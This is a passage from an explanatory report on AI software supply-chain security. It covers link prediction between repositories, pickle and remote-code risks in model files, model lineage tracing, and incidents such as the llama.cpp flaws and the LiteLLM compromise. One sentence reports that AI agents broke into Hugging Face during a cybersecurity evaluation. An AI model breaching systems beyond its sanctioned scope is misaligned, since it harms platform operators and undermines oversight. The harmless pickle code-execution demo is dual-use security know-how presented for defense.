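| Leafsort | 1 | 0 | Fernfinder, Chatbox |
| Fernfinder | 1 | -1 | Lumen, Leafsort |
| Chatbox | -1 | 1 | Leafsort |

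To keep the arithmetic short, let *W* leave the features unchanged, and let the raw attention score be the dot product of two repositories' features. Leafsort's raw scores are then 1 for itself, 1 for Fernfinder and -1 for Chatbox. The exponentials are 2.718, 2.718 and 0.368, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063. Chatbox hardly counts, which is sensible for a typo. Leafsort's new vector is:

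```
0.468 * (1, 0) + 0.468 * (1, -1) + 0.063 * (-1, 1) = (0.873, -0.405)
```

Both of Lumen's features are 0, so its raw scores are 0, and Lumen and Fernfinder each get a weight of 0.5. Lumen's new vector is (0.5, -0.5). Its documentation contains no hint that people use it for images, but its neighbour's does.

The dot product of the two new vectors is 0.5 × 0.873 + 0.5 × 0.405 = 0.639, which gives a score of 0.65. With the original features, which don't include information from the neighbours, the dot product would have been 0 and the score 0.50, meaning no evidence either way.

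The same calculation for all six pairs gives:

| Pair | Real connection | On record | Dot product | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leafsort and Fernfinder | Shared contributor | Yes | 1.064 | 0.74 |
| Lumen and Fernfinder | Dependency | Yes | 0.788 | 0.69 |
| Lumen and Leafsort | Pasted function | No | 0.639 | 0.65 |
| Lumen and Chatbox | None | No | -0.929 | 0.28 |
| Leafsort and Chatbox | Shared contributor | Yes | -1.176 | 0.24 |
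| Fernfinder and Chatbox | None | No | -1.457 | 0.19 |

Training would now change the learned numbers to reduce the loss. The largest part of the loss, about 1.4, comes from Leafsort and Chatbox, which have a recorded link but a low score. Training would therefore tend to raise that score, even though the link represents only a typo.

Lumen and Leafsort could cause the opposite problem, because a method that learns from records always starts by assuming that no record means no link. If the training sample of pairs with no known link happened to include them, they would add about 1.1 to the loss, and training would lower the score of a link that the algorithm is supposed to find. In a large collection, a random sample rarely includes a hidden link, so the damage is usually small.

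This calculation doesn't compare the two projects' code. Leafsort would have scored the same 0.65 if the student had written her own loading function and never opened Lumen's repository. A richer set of features could include the code itself, but SSAIF-GATE's abstract mentions only AI terms as features.

### What the two scores measure

AUC is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen true link above a randomly chosen false one. The example has four true links, counting the pasted function, and two false ones, so there are eight ways to choose one of each. The true link scores higher in seven of them. The exception is when the link between Leafsort and Chatbox is compared with the link between Lumen and Chatbox. The AUC is therefore 7/8, or 87.5%.

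Average precision comes from going down the ranked list. At each true link, one calculates what share of the pairs so far are true, and then averages these shares. The first three pairs in the table are all true, which gives 100% three times. The last true link is in fifth place, where four of the five pairs so far are true, or 80%. The average precision is 95%. (A real test would hide some links before training and use only those, so that the algorithm can't simply remember them.)

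Adding false pairs can lower the average precision without changing the AUC. Suppose the collection had 100 pairs just like Lumen and Chatbox, and 100 just like Fernfinder and Chatbox. The AUC would still be 87.5%. But 100 false pairs would rank above Leafsort and Chatbox, so the share of true pairs at that point would fall from 80% to about 4%, and the average precision from 95% to 76%.

The 96.1% average precision for SSAIF-GATE depends on the ratio of false to true links in the test. Researchers often test link prediction with equal numbers of each, in which case a random order would have an average precision of about 50%. If only one pair in 10,000 were truly linked, a random order would have about 0.01%. In their abstract, Lazarine and colleagues do not give the ratio, the dataset, the definition of a true link, how they chose false links, the names and scores of the rival methods, or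 the results with parts of SSAIF-GATE removed.

The definition of a true link matters most to anyone looking for pasted code. Testing an algorithm requires links known to exist, and the convenient ones are on record, such as forks, dependencies and shared contributors. Researchers can hide these links and check whether the algorithm finds them. But GitHub already lists forks, so finding them again has little practical use. A test would include links like the one between Lumen and Leafsort only if somebody had compared the code. An algorithm that is good at recovering forks may also be good at finding pasted code, but researchers would need to test that separately.

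The choice of false links can also make a test easy or hard. Two repositories picked at random are likely to have little in common, such as a speech recogniser and a program for designing drugs, so an algorithm that looks at AI terms can easily classify them as unlinked. This is much harder with two independent programs for identifying plants. Suppose that a method ranks true links above 96.1% of unrelated pairs, but above only 70% of unlinked pairs on the same subject. If one in 20 of the false links in the test were on the same subject, the overall AUC would still be 94.8%. In use, however, the pairs on the same subject would cause most of the errors, because many of them would rank near the top of the list.

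The abstract describes the competing methods only as "prevailing graph embedding methods". The group's 2020 review of such methods included node2vec, which learns from random walks through a graph, and LINE, which learns from the links directly. Beating methods like these would be a fair achievement, but it would be at least as informative to compare SSAIF-GATE with a much simpler method that ranks pairs of repositories by the number of AI terms they share. If this method alone reached an AUC of 93%, the neural network would add little. Removing one part of SSAIF-GATE at a time would show whether the attention to AI terms and the practice tasks each improve its predictions.

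### Alerts and shortlists

Suppose someone applied a good link predictor to a collection as large as the pipeline's. The following numbers are illustrative and not from the paper. A set of 39,115 repositories forms about 765 million pairs. If one pair in 10,000 is linked, the set contains about 76,500 true links. Suppose the predictor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other pairs, which is plausible for an AUC of around 95%.

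| | Pairs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Truly linked | 76,497 | 68,847 |
| Not linked | 764,895,558 | 76,489,556 |
| All | 764,972,055 | 76,558,403 |

Only about 0.09% of the alerts are correct (roughly one in 1,100). A person who spent one minute on each alert would need more than 600 working years to check them all. The method is nine times as likely to flag a true link as a false one, which is far better than chance, but there are 10,000 times as many false links.

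The result depends heavily on how common links are, and therefore on what counts as a link. In the 2020 graph, where 19% of pairs had a contributor in common, about two thirds of the same method's alerts would be correct. The pipeline's collection contains 28,067 forks of Hugging Face's own repositories. These forks add about one link per 27,000 pairs if a link means only the connection between a fork and its original. Counting two forks of the same original as linked too raises the total to at least 3.5 million links, or about one per 200 pairs.

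A predictor with a stricter cut-off would produce fewer alerts, but a higher share of them would be correct. If it caught 30% of the true links and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of the unlinked pairs, it would produce about 23,000 correct alerts and 7,600 wrong ones, so 75% would be correct.

A ranked shortlist is often even more practical. Lumen's maintainers have just discovered a flaw and want to know which of the 39,114 other repositories may share it. They need only the most likely candidates, not a prediction for each of the 765 million possible pairs. At the assumed rate, about four repositories are linked to Lumen. If three of them are in the top 20, the maintainers can check the list in an afternoon and find most of the linked repositories, even though 85% of the entries are wrong. A random list of 20 would contain a linked repository about once in 500 tries.

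An AUC of 94.8% doesn't show whether the top of the list is this good. It means that, on average, 5.2% of the unlinked repositories rank above a linked one, which is about 2,000 repositories in Lumen's case. Two very different methods could have this average:

- Method A puts about 2,000 unlinked repositories above every linked one. A shortlist of 20 would never contain a linked repository.
- Method B puts nine out of ten linked repositories at the very top, and the tenth near the middle of the list. A shortlist of 20 would contain almost everything.

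Average precision can help distinguish method A from method B. In a test with equal numbers of true and false links, method A would score about 84% and method B about 96%. SSAIF-GATE's 96.1% is close to method B's score, which is a good sign if Lazarine and colleagues used such a test.

The test is still only a rough guide to the first 20 places. If it uses 1,000 false links, each represents about 39 repositories in Lumen's full list. The test can distinguish a linked repository near the top from one in 2,000th place, but it can barely distinguish 10th place from 40th. To make that finer distinction, researchers would have to rank a repository against the whole collection and report how many of the top 20 are truly linked.

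### From a link to an inherited vulnerability

Even a perfect list of links would not show which projects are vulnerable. Leafsort inherits Lumen's flaw only if the link is real, the code passed from Lumen to Leafsort, that code included the flawed function, and the function is still in Leafsort in a form that an attacker can use.

The standard method does not show which repository copied from the other, because the dot product is the same in either order. Lumen and Leafsort score 0.65 whichever comes first. If the flaw began in Lumen, its maintainers need to find the projects that copied from Lumen, not the ones Lumen copied from. Some link prediction methods do estimate direction, but SSAIF-GATE's abstract does not mention it. The repositories' dates offer a clue, since the older one is more often the source, but they can mislead if an old project recently borrowed from a new one or if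 both took the code from somewhere else.

Comparing the files in two repositories can show whether the flawed code was part of what passed between them. *Tracing Vulnerable Code Lineage* (2021) describes tools that start from a file with a known vulnerability and look for copies of it, and of its earlier versions, in a nearly complete collection of open-source software. A match is direct evidence, so no prediction is necessary. But the search compares whole files, so it would miss the copy in Leafsort, where the student pasted one function into a file of her own.

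Clone detectors compare smaller pieces of code. Some recognise a function even if someone has renamed it, as the student did when she changed `load_checkpoint` to `read_weights`. The more thorough detectors can also handle added, deleted or rearranged lines, but they need a lot of computing power. In *Did You Forkget It?*, Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues (2025) consider it generally infeasible to run them on every version of every public project.

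Predicted links could therefore narrow the search for copies of a flaw. An algorithm such as SSAIF-GATE could pick 20 or 200 candidates from a large collection, and a clone detector could then check only those for the flawed function. Checking the wrong candidates would use some computing time, but nobody would have to read them. This approach would still miss copies in projects that the algorithm ranked too low to be picked.

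Even a fork, which is usually easy to trace to the original, may not meet the last condition, that the flaw is still present and usable. Lefeuvre and colleagues searched Software Heritage, an archive of source code from more than 400 million projects, for forks with known but unrepaired flaws. They combined the archive with a database that records which change introduced a flaw and which change fixed it. If a fork's history includes the change that introduced the flaw but not the one that fixed it, the fork may still be vulnerable.

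One example is PANDA, a tool for analysing how programs behave. It began as a fork of QEMU, which emulates computers, and developed separately for more than a decade. QEMU's maintainers fixed a serious flaw, CVE-2019-13164, but PANDA's history does not contain the fix. Tools that check only QEMU's repository would not detect this.

The search returned 53.5 million combinations of a fork and a flaw. The team reduced these to 1,040, mainly by dropping unpopular and inactive forks and less serious flaws. This kept the work manageable and says little about whether the rest were vulnerable. The later steps are more informative:

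| Result for the 1,040 combinations | Number |
|---|---|
| The fork lacked a file that the repair had changed | 454 |
| The database did not identify the repair precisely enough | 256 |
| The fork had copied in the repair | 135 |
| The fork had an equivalent repair | 60 |
| The fork had no repair that the team could find | 135 |

In 44% of the combinations, the fork had changed so much that the flaw probably no longer applied. The flaw still seemed to be present in 41% of the 330 combinations that the team could check properly. Lefeuvre and colleagues report a higher precision of 69% because they exclude the 135 combinations in which the fork had copied the fix, which a program could detect automatically.

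They then notified the maintainers and received answers on 13 of the combinations. The maintainers confirmed nine and rejected four, or about a third. These numbers are small, and two forks supplied more than half of the cases the team checked by hand, so the percentages could be quite different in another sample. But the rejections matter because the maintainers knew the software best, and the researchers had already read the code in each case and found no fix.

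Some dependency cases also drop out at this stage because a project may install a package with a flawed function and never call that function. In *Propagation-Based Vulnerability Impact Assessment for Software Supply Chains*, Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2025) write that tracing flaws from package to package, without looking at the functions inside, produces many false positives. A map that traces flaws from repository to repository would have the same problem.

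A predicted link is weaker evidence of a shared flaw than a fork or a dependency, because the link itself is uncertain and its direction may be unknown. Researchers could measure how many predicted links lead to a usable flaw. They could take a few dozen flaws that maintainers of AI projects have already fixed, and use clone detectors and manual checks to find the repositories that still contain the old code. They could then run the link predictor on data from before each flaw became public and count how many of those repositories appear in its top 20 results. Comparing this count with the results of a simple search for projects on the same subject, using the same flaws, would show how much the predictor adds.

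## Tracing recorded links and what runs when a model loads

Some connections between AI projects are already recorded, so they don't need to be predicted. A program's code usually identifies the models it downloads, and a model's page on Hugging Face may list its parent, the model it came from. Several research teams have followed such records, and one traced models with security warnings into more than 5,000 GitHub repositories. But fewer than a third of the models on Hugging Face have a parent listed, so a map drawn from these records has large gaps.

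Other teams have examined the model files themselves. Loading a model can run code on the user's computer, either from scripts that the developer posted with the model or from instructions inside the parameter file.

### Models that bring their own code

Most models need only their parameters and a short configuration file, because a library such as Transformers already contains the code for common designs. A model with a new design needs code that the library doesn't have, so its developer adds Python files to the model's repository. To use such a model, a programmer sets `trust_remote_code` to true. The library then downloads the files and runs them with the same access to the computer as any other program, so code that appears to define a new way of handling word order might also copy the programmer's passwords.

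Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, counted the repositories with such code on five model-sharing platforms:

| Platform | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1.7% | 36,697 | 2.1 million |
| OpenCSG | 3.2% | 6,165 | 193,000 |
| ModelScope | 4.6% | 3,193 | 69,000 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
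| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |

The team counted a repository if it had the tag `custom_code` or contained a file that the loading libraries look for, such as one whose name begins with `modeling_`. This test is broad because it also accepts `__init__.py`, which many ordinary Python folders contain, so some of these models may load without running any code from their repositories.

The share on Hugging Face is small, but it includes prominent models such as DeepSeek-R1. It also grew quickly for a time, and developers created 4,898 such repositories in April 2025, the busiest month in the study.

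Siddiq and colleagues then scanned only the code that could run during loading. A program started from the files that a library opens first and followed the function calls to find what other code they could reach, which reduced the collection from 128,487 Python files to 67,009. Siddiq's results are closer to the actual risk of loading a model than those from Lazarine and colleagues' pipeline, which scans whole repositories, including test scripts that a user of the model would never run.

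The team used Bandit and Semgrep, as Lazarine's pipeline does, and added two other tools. CodeQL follows data through a program, and YARA compares files with known signatures, many of them from malware. These are the results for Hugging Face:

| Tool | Repositories with findings | Most common finding | Share of the tool's findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 2,824 (7.7%) | `assert` statements | 78% |
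| Semgrep | 1,691 (4.6%) | NumPy functions in PyTorch code | 42% |
| CodeQL | 1,894 (5.2%) | Secrets that an attacker could guess by timing | 98% |
| YARA | 2,562 (7.0%) | Signature of a 3D graphics file format | 83% |

Much of this is harmless. `assert` statements rarely matter, and Siddiq and colleagues note that the YARA matches mostly identify file types and virtual machine checks, with no clear evidence of malware.

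CodeQL's main warning concerns programs that take slightly longer to reject a guess when more of it is correct, which can help an attacker work out a password. Many of the 34,132 warnings are probably false alarms, although Siddiq and colleagues interpret them as a sign of careless handling of secrets. Tools often recognise a secret by the name of its variable. A variable called `token` usually holds a login credential in a website's code, but in a language model's code a token is a piece of text, and comparing tokens is routine. Bandit's warnings about passwords left in the code, 11% of its findings, may have the same cause, since language model code often stores a short text under a name like `pad_token`.

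A more serious group of Semgrep results is the 1,557 findings of pickle in PyTorch code, about a third of the tool's findings on Hugging Face.

The platforms give users little protection. As of October 2025, only Hugging Face had documented automatic scans of uploads. OpenMMLab's maintainers review contributions by hand, and PyTorch Hub asks users whether they trust a repository. None of the five platforms runs custom code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage the code can do. The team read about 600 online discussions among developers and found that many developers misunderstood `trust_remote_code`, thinking it only allowed the library to read information about the model.

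### How a parameter file can run code

Custom code is visible as Python files in the repository, but instructions in a parameter file are harder to notice. Only some parameter file formats can contain instructions.

Serialization converts an object in a program's memory into a form that the program can save as a file. Deserialization rebuilds the object from the file. Developers serialize a trained model so that nobody has to train it again.

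*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) explains how the instructions in a pickle file work. Most of them put a value, such as a number or a name, on a stack, which is a temporary pile of data. The REDUCE instruction takes a function and its inputs from the stack and calls the function. Pickle needs this for objects that Python can rebuild only by calling a function, but whoever writes the file chooses the function.

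This harmless example shows the effect:

```python
import pickle

class Surprise:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return print, ("This ran during loading",)

data = pickle.dumps(Surprise())
pickle.loads(data)
```

The `__reduce__` method defines how pickle rebuilds the object, in this case by calling `print` with a message. `pickle.dumps` saves the function's name and the message, and `pickle.loads` calls the function, which prints the message. An attacker would instead choose a function that runs system commands. The real parameters could follow in the same file, so the model would still work normally.

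The main safer format is safetensors. A safetensors file starts with the length of its header, followed by the header, which lists the name, shape and position of each tensor (an array of numbers), and then the numbers themselves. The format has no instruction for calling a function. It also can't store a model's design or the state of its training, so the design has to come from somewhere else, which may be a Python file in the repository if the design is new. A model with its parameters in safetensors can therefore still require `trust_remote_code`.

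In March 2024, Casey and colleagues downloaded the 4,023 most popular model repositories on Hugging Face, which contained 22,834 model files. They classified 13,466, or 59%, as using unsafe formats. The team then added a small program to copies of 10,528 of these files. In 96% of the copies, the program ran and created a text file when someone loaded the model. This shows what an attacker could do with the formats, not that the original files were malicious.

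The 59% also includes files that carry very different risks. Pickle and formats built on it accounted for 8,604 files, or 38% of the total. Most of the others were NumPy files, which store arrays of numbers, and files in ONNX, a format for moving models between software libraries. NumPy does not load pickled objects unless the programmer allows it, and the team's attack on ONNX files worked only if the victim also ran a command stored in the file's description.

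Pickle is still common. *PickleBall* (2025) examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that downloads of those containing pickle files were still rising. Repositories that offered both pickle and safetensors had 1.7 billion downloads a month, but this figure doesn't show which format people used.

The loading software has become safer. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch's `torch.load` has by default blocked most functions that a pickle file might call. Programmers can switch this protection off, and older versions remain in use.

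### Following flagged models into other projects

A dangerous file can do harm only if somebody loads it. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) therefore looked for the users of 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged in its public database. They searched GitHub for each model's exact name. They also checked which other models had a flagged one listed as their parent, and which Hugging Face applications mentioned one in their code.

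| Where the team looked | Flagged models in use | Projects that used them |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages from those repositories | 68 | 185 packages |
| Models trained from a flagged model | 136 | 419 models |
| Applications on Hugging Face | 657 | 1,239 applications |

Anyone can check each of these links by opening the file and finding the name. But a name in a file doesn't prove that the program loads the model. The name that appeared most often, 976 times, belongs to a tiny model that Hugging Face made for automated tests.

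The team examined this more closely in 1,156 Python files, excluding test files. In 553 places, the code passed a flagged model to a loading function that either lacked suitable protection or had protection the programmer had not switched on. In 48 places, the programmer had set `trust_remote_code` to true. None of the recurring patterns in the code included a check of the model's origin or of whether someone had altered the file.

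This is much stronger evidence than a list of names, though 553 probably overstates the number of current dangers. It includes calls to `torch.load` that don't specify the protection, which recent versions of PyTorch apply by default. The automated scanner that produced the flags can also be wrong.

The figures for descendants are even harder to interpret. Only 43 of the 419 models trained from a flagged model had a flag of their own. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that vulnerabilities can pass from parent to child, but this depends on the kind of flaw. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further for a new task, starts by loading the parent's parameters and ends by saving the changed ones in a new file. A command hidden in the parent's pickle file would run on the developer's computer during fine-tuning, but it would not normally end up in the new file, because the developer's software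 writes that file from scratch. A flaw in the model's design or custom code could pass to the child, since developers usually copy both.

### Bills of materials and the graphs built on them

Nguyen and colleagues had to search for each model by name. They could have looked the models up if every project came with a complete software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of its components. This list gives each component's name and version and usually shows which components depend on which others. When a new vulnerability appears in a package, a company can search its lists to see which of its programs contain the affected version.

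For the invented program Leafsort, the list might include PyTorch and a package for opening photographs, but not Lumen, because the student only pasted in one of Lumen's functions.

Security tools normally compare a program's bill of materials, which lists its components, with a database of known vulnerabilities and report each match separately. In *Cascaded Vulnerability Attacks in Software Supply Chains*, Baird and Moin (2026) instead turned these lists into graphs, with one type of link from a component to the components it needs and another to its known vulnerabilities. A neural network with an attention mechanism then predicts whether a component has at least one known vulnerability. Their fuller paper, *Towards Predicting Multi-Vulnerability Attack Chains in Software Supply Chains* (2026), describes tests on bills of materials from 200 Python projects.

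The network classified 91.03% of components correctly, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 74.02%. The two differ because most components have no known vulnerability. When Baird and Moin removed the dependency lines in one test, the network found no vulnerable components, yet its accuracy was still 81.28%, which implies that about 19% of the components were vulnerable.

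For every 1,000 components, the published rates work out roughly as follows:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known vulnerability | 128 | 59 | 187 |
| No known vulnerability | 30 | 783 | 813 |
| Total | 158 | 842 | 1,000 |

The network gave the right answer for 911 components, but 783 of those were safe ones that it left alone. It missed 59 of the 187 vulnerable ones, so its recall was 68%. Its precision was 81%, because 128 of its 158 warnings were correct. The F1 score is calculated from these two numbers and ignores the 783 easy cases:

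```
F1 = 2 * precision * recall / (precision + recall)
   = 2 * 0.8084 * 0.6826 / (0.8084 + 0.6826)
   = 0.740
```

The F1 score is the better guide for someone who wants to find vulnerable components, but neither number measures the network's ability to discover new flaws. The scanner that supplied the correct answers had already listed each component's known vulnerabilities, and the network's input included a summary of their severity. Looking up the scanner's list would be simpler and more accurate. Baird and Moin describe the task as a feasibility check of whether the dependency lines contain useful information.

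The test without those lines gives only limited support for this, because the team removed them from a network that had already learned to use them and did not train a new one without them. A new network might have learned to manage with the other information.

Baird and Moin's larger aim is to predict chains of vulnerabilities, in which an attacker uses one to reach the next. They collected 35 documented chains of two to four vulnerabilities and trained a second, smaller network to recognise pairs from the same chain. It reached an AUC of 0.93 on data with two unrelated pairs for each true one. The same vulnerability could appear in both the training and test pairs, which they acknowledge can inflate the result. They have not yet shown that the method can predict an unknown chain, nor have they combined the two networks into one system.

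A bill of materials for AI also covers models and the data behind them. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic tool to generate one for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and none scored above 69.

Even this average overstates how complete the lists are. Every list received the full 20 points for its required fields, but these include details such as the list's own serial number, which gives no information about the model. The average for information that normally comes from a model card was only 20%. About 39% of the lists named a dataset. The tool can only reorganise what developers have published, so a new list format would not supply the missing facts.

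### Maps of model descent

Researchers can use the parent field on Hugging Face to draw family trees of models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) drew the largest such map in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. They downloaded the records of all 1.86 million models then on the site and linked each model to any parent listed in its record. The links cover fine-tuning, merging several models into one, compressing a model by storing its numbers less precisely, and adding a small trained part called an adapter.

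One tree begins with IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models in five generations. IBM's model has 18 children, but only two of those have children of their own. Some other trees are nearly 40 generations deep.

A derived model's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derived models have cards whose wording indicates that they were generated automatically. A user of a distant descendant may therefore have to read several older cards to find out where the model came from, and some of those cards may not exist.

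Laufer and colleagues could map only the relationships that developers had recorded. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that, of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, 29.6% had a recorded parent and 7.1% had a recorded training dataset. Some of the 70% without a recorded parent were trained from scratch and have none. Nobody knows how many have a parent that their developers didn't record.

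Other parts of the documentation are even sparser. *Responsible AI in the OSS*, a 2025 study by Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, examined 456,545 ready-to-use Hugging Face models. Developers had documented an evaluation for 15.9% of them and risks or limitations for only 2.2%. These risks are mostly problems such as biased answers, so the figure doesn't measure missing security warnings. But if about 98% of models lack a standard section of the model card, it would be unwise to rely on developers to record every borrowed file.

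Good performance didn't solve the problem. Among 789 models on a public leaderboard, those with higher scores were less likely to have documented risks.

A family tree of models also leaves out the programs that use them. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) used recorded links to connect 12,180 GitHub repositories with 3,988 language models and 708 datasets. Its map is much smaller than Laufer and colleagues' map, but more useful for someone who has found a flaw in a model and wants to warn the people whose software depends on it.

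### Finding a parent from the parameters

When a developer leaves the parent field empty, it may still be possible to identify the parent from the model's parameters. Fine-tuning usually changes parameters only slightly, so a child's parameters remain very similar to its parent's. Models that different teams trained from scratch have unrelated parameters, even if they share the same design.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool that estimates the probability that one model derives from another. The tool samples numbers from the same positions in both models and scores how closely they agree, where 1 means the two sets are proportional and 0 means they are unrelated. A compressed copy of the language model Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. The tool combines this score with three other comparisons to produce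 its estimate. It needs to download only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that may take up 15 gigabytes.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 15 models whose publishers had documented their origins, comparing each with eight possible parents. The tool identified the right parent in all 13 cases where it was among the eight, and accepted none of the 107 other pairs. The result is good, but the test was small. A tool that wrongly accepted 3% of unrelated pairs would have about a 4% chance of making no errors on 107 of them. On a site with millions of models, that error rate would produce many false links.

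The developers consider a false accusation the worst mistake the tool could make, because it amounts to a public claim that someone has copied a model. The tool therefore gives no firm answer when the evidence is weak. It can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers, because distillation doesn't copy any parameters.

Missing models also complicate tracing. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) addresses the harder task of working out a whole family tree, and assumes that the collection contains every model in that tree. On a real hub, a developer may have deleted an intermediate model or never published it. A method that doesn't allow for this could mistake a grandparent for a parent.

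### One model, two kinds of link

Distilbert-student is a small model that classifies the mood of a text, and Protect AI's database contains a warning about its pickle file. Nguyen and colleagues found the model's name in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 applications on Hugging Face. It is also listed as the parent of 24 other models, only four of which have switched to safetensors. Because these links are recorded rather than predicted, anyone could open the pages of the other 20 models and message their owners.

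Now suppose that Hugging Face also contains four invented models. A tool like modelDNA, with distilbert-student added to its list of possible parents, compares their parameters with those of the flagged model:

| Invented model | Where it came from | Link in the records | Link from the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerbot | Distilbert-student, named as its parent | Yes | Yes |
| Moodring | Distilbert-student, but the parent field is empty | No | Yes |
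| Gripe | The same older model as distilbert-student | No | Possibly, by mistake |
| Tonecheck | Trained from scratch, with a model card copied from Cheerbot | Yes, by mistake | No |

Even a careful reading of the records would miss Moodring. Comparing parameters finds it, but may also add Gripe, which is a sibling of the flagged model, not its child. This error is realistic because Bin Adil and Aamir's tool sometimes can't tell which of two closely related versions of Mistral-7B a model came from, and reports a tie.

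Records can also be wrong, as with Tonecheck, because Hugging Face doesn't verify the parent field. A wrong record is usually easier to resolve than a doubtful prediction, because the owner can correct the page. With Gripe, someone would have to ask the owner how they trained the model or compare it with more possible parents.

A researcher could begin with the recorded links, then use the parameters to search for models like Moodring. A link found either way only identifies a model worth checking. The repository's file list shows whether the model's own file is in pickle format, and a scanner can then look for suspicious instructions inside that file.

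Neither method would find the function that the student pasted into Leafsort, because neither the records nor a comparison of model parameters can reveal copied code.

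## What real attacks and discovered flaws show

An AI project can inherit a flaw from another project, but it can also become unsafe when attackers plant harmful code or operators leave servers open by mistake. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents targeted the Hugging Face platform itself and broke into it during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR described the incident that August.

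A map of links between projects would help most with inherited flaws. It could also help find the people who received planted code, though it would rarely give them any warning. The table sorts the cases by cause. Its answers about whether a map would have helped are judgements, because nobody had a complete map at the time.

| Cause | Case | Warning from a map? | Less damage with a map? |
|---|---|---|---|
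| Inherited flaw | Ten flaws in llama.cpp, August 2026 | Yes, for projects built on it | Yes, once a repair exists |
| Planted code | LiteLLM, March 2026 | Only if it included build tools | Partly |
| Planted code | LiteLLM, October 2026 | No | Partly, if ready within hours |
| Planted code | Malicious models on Hugging Face | No | Partly |
| Wrong setting | AI servers open to the internet, September 2026 | No | No |
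| Break-in at the platform | Hugging Face, July 2026 | No | Probably not |

### Ten flaws in llama.cpp

Llama.cpp is a free software library for running language models on one's own computer or phone. Ollama, LM Studio, GPT4All and hundreds of smaller programs run on it, so its flaws can affect their users too. In August 2026, two researchers from the security company Cyera presented ten flaws in it at the hacker conference DEF CON. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) describes how they found the flaws by reading the code and looking for places where one part of the program might release memory that another part was still using. An attacker who controls what goes into that memory next may be able to take over the program.

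Two of the flaws are in the server that comes with llama.cpp. Operators can save memory by setting this server to unload its model after a period without requests. If it starts unloading the model while still handling a request, it may read memory it has already released. Both flaws are rated critical on version 4.0 of the common severity scale, with a score of 9.2, but their score of 8.1 on version 3.1 is below the critical range.

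These two flaws affect only people who run the server with the unloading feature on, so a map with a single line from each program to llama.cpp would overstate their reach.

Another flaw was in sample code that shows developers how to build llama.cpp into an Android app. In an app based on this sample, closing a chat could free memory the model was still using to write its answer. Llama.cpp's maintainers have since replaced the sample, and Tokarev and Itach consider the flaw partly repaired. But developers had already copied the old sample into dozens of projects, and each copy keeps the flaw until its owner fixes it.

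This closely resembles the invented case of Leafsort, whose author pasted in a function from Lumen, but an app with the copied sample also needs the llama.cpp library, and there may be a record of that. The record alone doesn't show that the app contains the old sample, but a clone detector could search for the sample's functions in all public projects with a recorded link to llama.cpp. An algorithm would have to predict links only where a developer had copied the library too and left no record of it.

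A list of affected projects is less useful when there is no fix to pass on. On 1 June 2026, llama.cpp still had no fix for five of the ten flaws, including the two in the server. Tokarev and Itach could not complete the usual reporting process with the maintainers, who may have had too few people for the work, as many open-source projects do. The security company VulnCheck assigned the CVE numbers, and Tokarev and Itach published their own patches for the five unfixed flaws. With a map, someone could have sent those patches to the developers who needed them, or advised server operators to turn off the unloading feature in the meantime.

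### How attackers got into LiteLLM in March

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. Developers and automated systems install it 15 to 20 million times a week, according to the *Incident Report* (2026) from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public site for Python packages.

On 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded two altered versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. Both searched the user's computer for passwords, cloud account keys and other secrets, and sent them to the attackers. The second version's malware ran every time Python started, even if the user never opened a program that needed LiteLLM.

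The attackers had reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. According to LiteLLM's management in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), the project's build system, which tests and publishes new versions, ran Trivy automatically without specifying a version. After attackers tampered with Trivy, the build system ran the altered scanner. Every step of the build process could read the keys for publishing LiteLLM, so the scanner could copy them.

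A map of AI repositories would probably not have included this connection. Trivy is a general security tool that is not installed with LiteLLM, so LiteLLM's list of dependencies would not normally include it. A map that covered build tools could have been more useful, because the attack on Trivy was already public. Akamai (2026) dates that attack to 19 March. *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added* (Coopersmith, 2026) replies to a security mailing list message of 23 March, which warned that the attack was continuing and seemed to be growing.

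LiteLLM's team might therefore have had one to five days to stop using Trivy and replace the keys. But they could also have found Trivy in their own build settings. An automatic alert about the tools they used would have been enough, without a map of anyone else's projects.

Lazarine's pipeline scans code from GitHub, so it would have missed the malware in the LiteLLM attack however accurate its scanner was. The attackers uploaded their versions directly to PyPI, and the code on GitHub was clean, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

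### Who received the malware

The attack came to light because a computer crashed at FutureSearch, a company that uses LiteLLM in its AI research product. A code editor plugin had installed the package as a dependency of other software. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that a mistake in the malware made it start more and more copies of itself until the machine stopped working. An engineer investigated, and the company notified PyPI and LiteLLM's maintainers.

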